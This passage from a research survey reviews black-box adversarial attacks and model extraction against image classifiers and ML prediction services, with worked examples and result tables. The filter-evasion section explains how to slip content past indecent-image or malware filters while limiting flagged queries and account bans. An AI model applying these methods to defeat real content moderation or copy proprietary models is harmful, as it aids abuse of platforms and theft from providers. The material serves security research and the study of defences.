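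They also tried the attack on Google Cloud Vision. The original photograph showed skiers, and "dog" was not among its labels. Starting from a picture of a dog, the attack produced an image that looked like the skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. Each pixel could differ from the original photograph by up to 0.1, twice the limit in the ImageNet tests. This single example shows that the attack can work on a commercial service, but not how often it succeeds.

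### Attacks that waste the scores they get

The factor of 4.3 measures how much the missing scores hindered one attack, and they might hinder a better attack less. Suya and colleagues investigated this by adapting Square Attack to top-k replies. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they started from an image of the target class and moved towards the original. The NES version's rule for when to move closer didn't work for Square Attack, so they replaced it with a threshold that halves after ten consecutive unsuccessful rounds.

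They then ran targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries and only the top class's score visible. The adapted Square Attack clearly beat the NES version as the number of queries grew, but it mostly lost to SignFlip, a label-only attack that keeps the target class ranked first.

The two attacks designed for top-k scores made poor use of the extra information, since an attacker who sees the top score could run SignFlip instead. Published results therefore probably overstate how much protection a provider gets by truncating scores. Suya and colleagues cite a success rate of 20% for the best label-only attack at 10,000 queries and nearly 100% for attacks with full scores. An attacker with only the top score should be able to reach at least 20%, but how much higher they could get is unknown. The obvious remedy is to add the score to a label-only attack, but the first experiments by Suya and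 colleagues suggested that this isn't straightforward.

*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds scores to a label-only attack that moves along the decision boundary, and shows that this combination can work, at least when all scores are available. The attack follows an estimated gradient from the original image until the label changes, then uses bisection to find the boundary. From there it estimates the gradient again and searches along a semicircle for a boundary point closer to the original.

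The "top-K" in the paper's full title refers to the attacker's goal, which is to push the true class out of the K highest-ranked classes or to replace all K of them with chosen ones. With K = 1, this is ordinary evasion. The attack needs the scores of every class, not just the top K.

Reza and colleagues compared their attack with Square Attack on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, and limited the total size of the change. With that limit set to 4, their attack succeeded in 71.6% of ordinary targeted attacks after 10,000 queries, compared with 35.5% for Square Attack. When the attacker had to replace the top four classes, their attack succeeded 63.4% of the time after 40,000 queries and Square Attack 19.7%. In untargeted attacks with the same size limit and only 1,000 queries, both succeeded about 75% of the time.

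Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring how much scores help the attacker. They ran the boundary search several times from the same starting points on 100 images and varied only how it estimated the gradient. One version used only whether each noisy copy met the attacker's goal, while the others also used scores. For ordinary targeted attacks, every version with scores found smaller changes to the images than the version without them. With several target classes, however, adding up the changes in their scores did worse than ignoring the scores. A noisy copy can raise the total while one of the targets falls out of the top K, so the sum can push the gradient estimate in the wrong direction. The final attack avoids this by giving weight to a target class only when its score and the outcome moved in the same direction.

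Parts of this method might work with top-k scores. At the boundary of an ordinary targeted attack, the target is tied for first place, so a reply with the top two or three scores would usually include it. The first stage would need a different starting point, such as an image of the target class, which Ilyas and colleagues used. Reza and colleagues tested the method only with full scores.

Newer papers still leave out the top-k case. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) divides black-box attackers into those who see only the final decision and those who see the scores of all classes, and its own attack needs every class's score. It cites attacks on web services as a motivation, although many such services return only a few top scores. A defence paper, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), makes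 a similar division and describes score-based attacks as generally stronger.

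## Evasion with labels only

The toy classifier h(x) = sigmoid(3·x1 + 4·x2 − 5) gives the same label to (1, 1) and every point near it. An attacker who estimates a slope there by comparing two labels, as ZOO and NES do with scores, therefore gets zero. The attacker can instead train a surrogate model on the target's labels and calculate the surrogate's slopes, or search along the target's decision boundary, where even a tiny change can flip the label.

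### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

Adversarial examples often transfer, which means that an input altered to fool one model also fools another model built for the same task. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), this happens even between models trained with different techniques. The difficulty for the attacker is that training a surrogate normally takes a large labelled dataset. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, let the target do the labelling:

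1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, and choose a type of model that suits the task.
2. Query the target for the label of each input, and train the surrogate on these labels.
3. For each input, use the surrogate to calculate how the score of the assigned label changes with each feature. Shift every feature by a fixed amount in the direction that raises this score, and add the shifted copy to the collection.
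4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. The collection doubles in each round.
5. Craft adversarial examples on the surrogate and send them to the target.

In the toy classifier, if the surrogate already has positive weights, a shift of 0.1 would take the input (1, 1) and produce the new input (1.1, 1.1), which is farther from the boundary. Papernot and colleagues got better surrogates by reversing the direction every few rounds, which would also produce inputs such as (0.9, 0.9). In one test, the reversal raised the surrogate's agreement with the target's labels from 78% to 89%. Choosing new inputs with random noise didn't work.

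"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" describes an attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on digit images the attackers uploaded and returned only labels. The attackers never saw the network's design. Starting from 150 images, they trained a surrogate that classified only 81% of digits correctly, compared with 95% for MetaMind's network, but MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made with it. They repeated the attack with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, which grew to 6,400 inputs after six doublings. That surrogate was only 67% accurate, but MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it.

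Models hosted by Amazon and Google were easier to fool. With 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate, the success rates were 96.19% against Amazon's model and 88.94% against Google's. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the attack did not use them.

These conditions were easy for an attacker. The images were small and grey, any wrong label counted as a success, and each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, six times the limit in the ImageNet tests of Ilyas and colleagues. Under the same limit, 64% to 69% of the examples made from photographs of traffic signs transferred. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, objected that nobody had yet shown that the method worked on more varied images. Transfer is also less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

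Defensive distillation is a defence that trains a network to give scores very close to 0 or 1, which leaves an attacker almost no gradient to follow. A surrogate trained on the network's labels still has usable gradients, and its adversarial examples fooled the distilled network. Training the target on adversarial examples protected it much better, provided the changes in those examples were large enough. When Papernot and colleagues trained a network on examples with changes of 0.15 per pixel, surrogate examples with changes of 0.3 fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they trained it on examples with changes of 0.3, the rate fell to 1.31%.

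### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues proposed an attack that needs neither a surrogate nor training data. Their Boundary Attack starts with an input that the model already gets wrong and gradually moves it towards the original. For an untargeted attack, the starting point can be random noise. For a targeted one, it is a photograph of the target class. Each round has three steps:

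1. Move a little in a random direction that keeps the distance to the original the same.
2. Move slightly closer to the original.
3. Query the model. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.

For example, suppose the original is (1, 1) and the attacker starts at (0, 1), which is "negative" and a distance of 1 from the original. The first proposal, (0.14, 1.27), is closer, at 0.9, but the model labels it "positive", so the attacker rejects it. The next proposal, (0.14, 0.73), is just as close and still "negative", so the attacker keeps it. After many rounds, the walk ends near (0.76, 0.68), the boundary point closest to the original, at a distance of 0.4.

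Where the boundary is nearly straight, about half of all small sideways steps should stay on the wrong-label side. The attack therefore shortens its steps if the share falls well below half, and lengthens them if it is near half or higher.

On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found changes whose median squared size was less than half that of the Carlini & Wagner attack, a standard method that uses the model's weights. DeepFool, which also uses the weights, found slightly smaller changes than the Boundary Attack. Having only labels therefore hardly limited how small a change the attacker could eventually find, but it made the search very long. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries per image on average before it stopped improving, although far fewer were enough for a change that people wouldn't notice.

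Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognised over 500 brands and one that recognised over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the attack used only the top name and still fooled both models. Most of the changes to the images were much larger than on the ImageNet networks, and some left slight visible noise.

### Turning labels into a distance

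Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the random walk with a quantity that the attacker can minimise. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original input to the first wrong label in that direction. From (1, 1) in the toy example, g is 2/3 when the attacker only lowers x1, 1/2 when they only lower x2, and 0.4 when they lower both in the ratio 3 to 4. The label jumps from one value to another, but g usually changes gradually as the direction turns. The attacker can therefore estimate its gradient in the same way as with scores:

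gradient of g ≈ (g(θ + β·u) − g(θ)) / β · u

Here u is a random direction and β is a small number, set to 0.005 in the experiments. Opt-attack averages this estimate over 20 random directions and then turns θ towards smaller distances. On ResNet-50, it reached an average distance of 3.11 after about 237,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 3.77 after 261,000. Opt-attack also works on boosted decision trees, which have no gradient even for someone with full access to the model. About 30,000 queries were enough to find small adversarial changes for these trees.

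Opt-attack needs many queries because each value of g takes a bisection. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of these bisections by testing only whether the boundary is closer in a new direction than in the old one. The attacker goes the old distance in the new direction and sends one query. If the label there is wrong, the boundary must be closer in the new direction.

Suppose the current direction is (−1, 0), with a distance of 2/3, and the attacker tries (−1, −0.3). The point 2/3 away in that direction is about (0.36, 0.81), and the model labels it "negative", so the new direction is better. Sign-OPT tests 200 random changes of direction this way. It adds up the ones that helped, subtracts the ones that didn't, and turns θ accordingly.

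After 30,000 queries on ResNet-50, Sign-OPT's average distance was 2.99, compared with 16.77 for Opt-attack and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack. After 160,000 queries it was 1.21, better than the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack's 1.51 in the same test.

### A gradient direction from the signs of random probes

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate the gradient of the model itself, at a point on the boundary. The attacker sends B probes a short distance δ away from the boundary point x, in random directions u_1 to u_B, each of length 1:

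direction ≈ (1/B) · the sum over b of φ(x + δ·u_b) · u_b

The value of φ is +1 if the probe has a label the attacker wants and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the attacker on the toy classifier wants "negative" and has found the boundary point (1/3, 1) by bisection. Four probes could give these results:

| Probe direction | Label | φ | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | positive | −1 | (−1, 0) |
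| (0, 1) | positive | −1 | (0, −1) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | negative | +1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | negative | +1 | (−0.8, −0.6) |

The average of the contributions is (−0.3, −0.6). The logit falls fastest in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), so the estimate from four labels is only about 10 degrees off. Chen and colleagues proved that, for a smooth model, the expected direction approaches the true one as δ shrinks. The formula doesn't give the gradient's length, which the attacker doesn't need.

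In practice, bisection stops slightly to one side of the boundary, so too many probes get the same label. To correct for this, the attack subtracts the average value of φ from each φ before computing the sum. If all the probes got the same label, the uncorrected sum would point in a random direction, while the corrected sum would be zero.

The full attack repeats three steps:

1. Bisect between a misclassified input and the original to find a boundary point.
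2. Estimate the gradient direction there, with 100 probes in the first round and more in later ones.
3. Jump in that direction. In round t, the jump starts at the current distance to the original divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the label is wrong.

The next round begins with another bisection towards the original. In the toy example, the first jump goes from (1/3, 1) to about (0.04, 0.40). Bisecting from there towards the original at (1, 1) gives a boundary point 0.43 away from it, compared with 0.67 before the jump and a minimum possible distance of 0.4.

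### What missing scores cost, and how the cost fell

Ilyas and colleagues give the clearest measure of how many queries a label-only attack needs. They attacked the same network, Inception-v3, using three kinds of reply. In the label-only case, they ran their top-score attack but estimated the missing score from the labels of noisy copies of the image. Each gradient estimate needs many scores, and each estimated score needs many queries, so the query counts multiply.

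The table sets the label-only result beside those for more detailed replies, all for targeted attacks with a limit of 0.05 per pixel.

| Reply | Attack | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | Square Attack | 100% | 2,859 |
| All scores | NES | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class with its score | NES, starting from the target class | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label | NES with noisy copies | 90% | 2.7 million |

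The NES attack needed over 200 times as many queries without scores as with them. Much of the increase was due to the method, because attacks designed for labels soon did far better. The next table compares four such attacks, all untargeted, on ResNet-50. The distances after a fixed number of queries come from Chen and colleagues, and the last column comes from *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023).

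| Attack | Median distance after 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 | Queries to reach a median distance of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 | 4,555 |
| Opt-attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 | 9,731 |
| Sign-OPT | not tested | not tested | not tested | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 1,752 |

For an image of this size, a distance of 10 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.026 per colour value. The Boundary Attack's results are not very consistent, with a distance of 31.95 after 5,000 queries in one test and 10 after 4,555 in the other. Debenedetti and colleagues ran the attacks with some later optimisations, which may explain the difference. Query counts from different papers are only roughly comparable.

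Score-based attacks still needed fewer queries than label-only attacks on ResNet-50, but no longer hundreds of times fewer. In tests by Reza and colleagues, Square Attack brought about 75% of images within a distance of 4 using 1,000 queries. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, had a median distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 2.30 after 5,000, so it probably needed a few thousand queries to bring half of its images within 4.

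The gap was wider for targeted attacks. HopSkipJump's median distance from the original image was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, while Square Attack had brought 35.5% of images within a distance of 4 after 10,000 queries.

When the limit applies to each pixel instead of the total change, simple random searches do best. RayS moves every pixel up or down by the same amount. In each round, it reverses the direction for all pixels in a rectangle and sends one query to check whether this brings the boundary closer. It bisects to find the new distance only if the boundary is closer. Debenedetti and colleagues found that RayS needed a median of 328 queries on ResNet-50 to get within 8/255, or about 0.03, per pixel, while HopSkipJump needed 3,591. SignFlip, the label-only attack that beat both top-score attacks in tests by Suya and colleagues, is another random search, which flips the signs of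 randomly chosen parts of the change.

More recent attacks try to get more information from each label. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without bisecting in either. The attacker queries both directions at the same trial distance, and if only one of them fools the model, that direction is better. From (1, 1), a trial distance of 0.6 would show that lowering x2 is better than lowering x1, because (1, 0.4) is "negative" while (0.4, 1) is "positive". *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) aims to find the best direction in fewer rounds.

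Attackers can also use a surrogate model to guide a label-only boundary search. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) did this with a pre-trained surrogate in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*. With budgets of 100 and 250 queries, their attack succeeded about five times as often as the attacks they compared it with. However, the attacker must already have a suitable surrogate.

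### Queries that set off the filter

All these counts treat every query as equally expensive, which is reasonable for a service that charges by the query. A filter for indecent images or malware is different. If a user uploads a harmless picture, nothing happens, but if the filter flags the picture, the platform may restrict or close the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate an attack's cost as

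cost = all queries · c0 + flagged queries · c_flagged

where c0 is the small basic cost of any query and c_flagged the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. By this measure, boundary searches are expensive, because they keep crossing to the side that the filter flags. In the ResNet-50 tests, the original class played the part of the forbidden content. About half of the queries by Opt-attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump were flagged, 74% of those by RayS, and 84% of those by the Boundary Attack.

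Attackers can reduce the share of queries that get flagged by changing how they measure distance. Suppose the toy classifier is a filter that flags "positive" inputs, and the attacker wants to find the crossing between (0, 1) and (1, 1) to within 0.001. Starting from the harmless side and moving in small steps produces only one flagged query, but many harmless ones. As a compromise, the attacker can take large steps until the filter flags a query, then go back one step and continue in small steps.

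| Search | Queries in total | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 10 | 5 |
| Steps of 0.03, then of 0.001 | 16 | 2 |
| Steps of 0.001 | 334 | 1 |

It is much harder to keep HopSkipJump's random probes from being flagged. They are informative because the attacker doesn't know which side of the decision boundary they will land on, so about half of them get flagged. Opt-attack instead measures distances to the boundary, which the attacker can approach from the harmless side. This makes Opt-attack attractive again, although it is one of the oldest and least efficient label-only attacks. Using small steps instead of bisection cut the number of flagged queries it needed to reach a median distance of 10 from 4,975 to 686, compared with 953 for HopSkipJump.

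The stealthy attacks made fewer flagged queries but many more harmless ones. Across the attacks that limit the total change, the stealthy versions sent 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total as the originals. The two-stage search would have needed far fewer queries in total, but with it none of these attacks got below HopSkipJump's number of flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that attacking a real filter this way may not be worthwhile.

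RayS was a better starting point. On three test tasks, its stealthy version needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to bring the change to each pixel within 8/255. This was less than half as many as the original RayS needed, and the total number of queries grew by a factor of only 2.1 to 3.4. A variant that used the two-stage search and stopped measuring once a direction was clearly better cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and harmless ones by 8%, compared with the original.

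They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of indecent images, using 200 pictures. Real services accept only whole-number colour values from 0 to 255, so the attacker can't locate the boundary more finely than 1/255. Probably for this reason, the detector was much harder to fool than the research models, and the attacks had to change pixels by up to 32/255, which is noticeable. The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, with 79 flagged.

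Debenedetti and colleagues applied this to a social network using Meta's published rules, which at the time blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations. An attacker who moved to a new account each time would need about 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the stealthy one. That would do little to stop someone who can buy accounts in bulk. The estimate doesn't account for systems that recognise an attack from a series of similar queries.

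An attacker with scores would face these penalties too. Most score-based attacks start from the forbidden image, so the filter flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. Adversarial examples built on an existing surrogate avoid this problem, because the attacker sends nothing to the filter before the final attempt, but they fail more often. Training a surrogate on the filter's labels brings the problem back, because the attacker has to submit forbidden content to find the filter's decision boundary.

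## Copying a model's behaviour from scores, rounded scores and labels

The surrogate that fooled MetaMind's digit classifier was only 81% accurate, but someone who wants to stop paying for a service, or to sell a rival one, needs a copy that agrees with the original almost everywhere. Tramèr and colleagues measured how many queries it takes to make such a copy from exact scores, rounded scores or labels alone. They trained most of the target models themselves, on public data such as census records and handwritten digits. They counted how often the copy and the target gave the same label on held-out records and on randomly drawn inputs.

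### One equation per score

An exact score reveals the logit, and in a logistic regression the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. Three queries are enough for the toy classifier h(x) = sigmoid(3·x1 + 4·x2 − 5):

| Input | Score | Logit | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.8808 | 2 | w1 + w2 + b = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2689 | −1 | w2 + b = −1 |
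| (1, 0) | 0.1192 | −2 | w1 + b = −2 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w1 = 3, and subtracting the third from the first gives w2 = 4, so b is −5. A model with d features takes d + 1 queries, as long as no equation follows from the others. Random inputs almost always meet this condition, so the attacker can send them all in one batch. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and their copies matched the targets on every input they tested. A model trained on a million records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a thousand, if both use the same features.

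When a model has more than two classes, each reply contains several scores and so gives the attacker several equations. These are no longer linear, and the attacker solves them approximately by training a copy until it reproduces the scores. For a census model with 530 parameters, 265 queries were enough to train a copy that agreed with the target on 99.96% of test records. Across all the multiclass regressions, perfect copies took 260 queries on average.

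Neural networks took more queries, because training can end with a copy that fits the replies imperfectly. The networks in this test were small, with one hidden layer of 20 units. For a network with 2,225 parameters, the copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of test records when the attacker made half as many queries as there were parameters, and on 99.89% with twice as many queries as parameters. Agreement above 99.9% took an average of 5,410 queries.

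The method also worked on models that the researchers had trained on Amazon's live service. By default, Amazon divided each numeric feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight, without telling clients where the bins began and ended. The researchers found the bin edges by bisecting along each feature to locate jumps in the score, and then solved the equations. Copying a census model took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15.

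A copy can also reduce the number of queries a privacy attack needs. Earlier researchers had reconstructed faces from a face recognition model by searching for the image that gave a person the highest score. Doing this for all 40 people in the model by querying it directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed the faces from the copy, and the results looked the same as those from the original.

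### Scores as names for the leaves of a tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether income is above 40, and each path ends in a leaf with a fixed label and score. It has no weights to solve for. BigML calculated each leaf's score from the training records that had reached it, so two leaves with the same label usually had different scores. Tramèr and colleagues used the label and score together to identify the leaf.

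Suppose a lender's tree uses income and housing, and an applicant who rents and has an income of 50 gets "approve" with a score of 0.81. The attacker copies the tree as follows:

1. Vary the income and keep the housing fixed. If the reply changes at 40 and at 60, the leaf covers incomes between those two values. Bisection finds both edges.
2. Vary the housing and keep the income fixed. If "owner" gives "approve" with a score of 0.88, it leads to another leaf, although the label is the same.
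3. Write down the rule for the first leaf: renters with incomes from 40 to 60 get "approve" at 0.81.
4. Repeat the procedure from an input in each new leaf, until no new leaves turn up.

BigML also accepted queries with missing features. When a query lacked the feature the tree needed next, BigML returned the label and score stored at that point in the tree and listed the features used so far. An attacker could therefore start from an empty query and work down from the top of the tree. For a tree with 318 leaves that predicted a taxpayer's state, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. On BigML's live service, the attack copied a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves exactly, using 1,150 queries in about ten minutes.

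The basic version missed leaves when several had the same label and score. A tree that predicted how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 different combinations of label and score, so the search missed many of them, and the copy agreed with the target on only 86.40% of random inputs. Searching the tree from the top down still gave a perfect copy.

### The price of labels

An attacker who sees only labels can collect labelled inputs and train a copy on them. The inputs closest to the target's decision boundary are the most useful, but the attacker doesn't know where that boundary is. Adaptive retraining uses the copy's boundary as a guess. The attacker trains a first copy on random inputs, queries the target on inputs near the copy's boundary, where its predictions are least certain, then retrains the copy with the new labels and repeats the process.

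For example, suppose the current copy of the toy classifier has the boundary 3·x1 + 3·x2 = 5. The attacker might query (0.5, 1.1), which is just on the "negative" side of that boundary. The target labels it "positive", so the next copy's boundary will move. The attacker would have learned nothing from querying (3, 3), because both models label it "positive".

| Target | Queries with exact scores | Queries with labels | Agreement from labels |
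|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Softmax regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.16% |

For two-class models, Lowd and Meek's line searches needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation-solving, but gave more accurate copies than retraining with the same number of queries. However, retraining still works when the service converts raw inputs into features itself.

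The table understates the value of scores for neural networks, because the copies trained on scores were also better. On the census network, about 99% agreement took one or two score queries per parameter, compared with an average of 100 label queries per parameter. Choosing inputs adaptively hardly helped with neural networks. Recovering a network's weights from labels is harder, and Ito and colleagues did it on networks only 16 units wide.

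These factors of 50 or 100 add up to little money. Google's minimum price at the time was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so the 108,200 labels would have cost about $54. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker who needed many more queries than that would save money over paying for predictions, but an attacker who wants the copy to get past a fraud detector may not care about saving money.

"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" reports no attempt to copy decision trees from labels alone, and predicts that retraining would do badly at it. Theory also suggests that copying trees depends heavily on having scores. For trees with only yes-or-no features, the score-based path-finding attack takes a number of queries that grows with the number of leaves times the number of features. The best label-only method the paper identifies has a bound that grows with 2^depth. A lopsided tree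 with 30 leaves can be 29 levels deep, and 2^29 is over 500 million.

### Rounding blurs equations but merges leaves

An attacker who solves equations can simply treat rounded scores as exact. With the same three queries as before, the copies of the toy classifier come out like this:

| Decimals | Scores received | w1 | w2 | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 0.8808…, 0.2689…, 0.1192… | 3.00 | 4.00 | −5.00 |
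| Two | 0.88, 0.27, 0.12 | 2.99 | 3.98 | −4.98 |
| One | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.04 | 4.39 | −5.24 |

Even scores rounded to one decimal give a usable copy here, partly because the inputs are well chosen. Rounding causes much larger errors in the logit when the score is close to 0 or 1. At (0, 0) the score is 0.0067, which rounds to 0.01 at two decimals, so the attacker would calculate a logit of −4.60 instead of −5. At one decimal the score rounds to 0.0, which has no finite logit.

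Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rounded the scores of their softmax regressions. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, so BigML's five-decimal format gave no protection. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone with the same number of queries.

Rounding affected attacks on classification trees differently. For four of the six trees tested, rounding scores to three or four decimals severely damaged the attack. The attack on the other two did not weaken until scores were rounded to two decimals. One of these was the tax tree, whose 51 possible labels may have helped keep its leaves distinguishable.

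The difference comes from how the attacker uses the score. When the attacker solves equations for the model's weights, a small error in the score causes a small error in the weights, and extra queries can average it out. In an attack on a decision tree, the score identifies the leaf, so it only has to differ from the scores of other leaves. If two neighbouring leaves both return "approve", with scores of 0.8124 and 0.8131, four decimals distinguish them, but at two decimals both become 0.81. The attacker then misses the test that separates them and may never find the leaves further down that branch, even after repeating the same queries.

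Rounding confidence scores did nothing to stop attackers from copying regression trees, which predict a number such as a medical bill. In the trees tested, every leaf predicted a different number, so the prediction itself identified the leaf. A provider could round the predictions too, but honest customers would then get less precise predictions for their money.

### Copying deep networks with unrelated pictures

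An image classifier such as ResNet-34 has more than 20 million weights, so an attacker can't expect to recover them all with a few queries. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) aimed only for a copy that did the same job. They sent the target randomly chosen photographs from ImageNet and recorded the full confidence vectors it returned. They then trained their own network, already pre-trained on ImageNet, to return the same vectors. The attacker didn't need to know the target's design, its training data or even what its classes meant.

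With 60,000 queries, a copy of a classifier for 256 kinds of object reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the original. A copy of a bird classifier reached 68.0%, compared with 76.5% for the original. Only about 1% of the 200 bird species were among ImageNet's categories, so the copy had learned to recognise most of the birds from the original's scores on pictures of other things.

Orekondy and colleagues then made the object classifier's outputs less detailed. The table gives the copy's accuracy as a share of its accuracy with full scores.

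| Reply | Share of the accuracy with full scores |
|---|---|
| All 256 scores, two decimals | 99% |
| Top five scores | 96% |
| Top two scores | 91% |
| Label | 76% to 84% |

The second score alone closed about half of the gap between labels and full scores. The range for labels covers every query budget tested, so more queries, up to the largest of those budgets, didn't close the gap.

Scores can also help the attacker choose the next picture. In a second version of the attack, the attacker learned which kinds of picture to send, partly from the gap between the target's two highest scores. A large gap suggested that the picture resembled something in the target's training data. A service that returns only labels does not reveal this gap. When the attacker's collection included suitable bird pictures, this version reached 68.3% accuracy on the bird classifier with 10,000 queries instead of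 60,000.

*Knockoff Nets* also copied a commercial service that described faces, for about $30 in query fees. The copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy. The service returned confidence scores, which the attack normally relies on. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-examined the attack and lists a complete probability vector for every query among the attack's assumptions. Researchers still use the attack as a standard test, for instance in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

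### Why copies learn faster from scores

Training changes a copy in proportion to the difference between its score and the score it is trained towards. Suppose the attacker's copy of the toy classifier is already perfect and the next training example is (1, 1). If the target returned its score, both scores are 0.8808 and the copy doesn't change. If the target returned only "positive", the attacker has to train towards a score of 1, so the difference is 0.12 and training raises the logit even though the copy was right.

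Labels for inputs on both sides of the decision boundary let the attacker locate it, but only as precisely as the inputs nearest to it allow. Inputs further away add little. With scores, the attacker can use any input to correct the copied model, however far that input is from the boundary.

The advantage of full scores over labels grows with the number of classes. A picture of a wolf might get 60% for "husky", 30% for "shepherd dog" and almost nothing for "teapot", which tells the attacker about three classes at once. Full scores help even more when the pictures are unrelated to the model's task. If a bird classifier receives a photograph of a piano, the top species is close to arbitrary, but the attacker can still learn from the full scores how the network reacts to shapes and colours.

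A copy trained on scores can be more accurate than the original. When Orekondy and colleagues queried the object classifier with its own training images, the copy's accuracy was 82.6%, nearly four points above the target's. They attribute this to the scores, which make a network less likely to become overconfident about individual training examples.

### Copying without any pictures

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) groups attackers by the data they start with: data from the target's own field, data from another field, or none. An attacker with none has to invent the inputs. In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) drew a random set of scores, such as 70% "cat" and 30% "frog", and altered an image of random noise until their current copy of the model returned those scores. They sent the image to the target, trained the copy on the reply, and repeated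 the process. People can't recognise anything in the resulting images.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the copy reached 80.79% accuracy, compared with 91.93% for the target. This took around 750 million queries, which the researchers priced at $187,500. They considered that cheap next to hiring experts and collecting data.

Rounding to two decimals barely changed the results on CIFAR-10 and three other image collections. The largest change was an improvement, from 92.03% to 96.69% on handwritten digits, so differences of a few points in these tests may be chance. On the digits and on a set of Japanese characters, rounding to one decimal weakened the attack but did not stop it. With no decimals, the copies still reached over 80%. Scores rounded this way are 1 for any class above one half and 0 for the rest, so they carry about as much information as a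 label, and sometimes less, because every class can round to 0.

Yuan and colleagues also tested replies that contained only the top class and its score. The attacker split the remaining probability equally among the other classes, so if "cat" had 0.73, each of the other nine classes got 0.03. This worked about as well as full scores on the digits and characters, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 69.64%.

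DFME, an influential early method, trains an image generator to find inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. To improve the generator, it estimates how the target's output changes with the image by comparing scores, much as ZOO does for evasion, and this takes many queries. Later attacks needed far fewer, and many of them work with labels. One newer approach trains two copies and looks for images on which they disagree, which the attacker can do without querying the target. At least one copy must be wrong about each such image, and a single label from the target shows which.

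Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) improved on this approach in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* and compared it with DFME. With 10 million labels, their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 85.24% accuracy, while DFME reached 59.09% with 30 million full score vectors. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their copy reached 56.42% and DFME's reached 24.26%, compared with 77.28% for the target model. The comparison shows how much the method matters, but not that labels are as good as scores, because nobody tested the newer attack with scores.

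An attacker without real pictures also can't check how good the copy is. One earlier label-only attack produced a copy with 51.43% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and one with 74.10% after 8.8 million, and the attacker would not have known which to keep. Nguyen and colleagues' method made these swings in accuracy much smaller.

Image generators have since reduced query counts again. *DiMEx* (2026) criticises older attacks for wasting queries on noise. It starts from a pre-trained image generator, and its budget is typically below 100,000 queries. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate "a photo of" each class, pre-trained a copy on the pictures, and then refined it with the target's labels. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where the targets' accuracy was about 92% to 96%.

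| Attack | Reply | Queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | All scores | about 750 million | 80.79% |
| Yuan and colleagues | All scores, two decimals | about 750 million | 80.31% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Top class with its score | about 750 million | 69.64% |
| DFME | All scores | 30 million | 59.09% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Label | 10 million | 85.24% |
| Shi and colleagues | Label | 5,000 | 81.5% |

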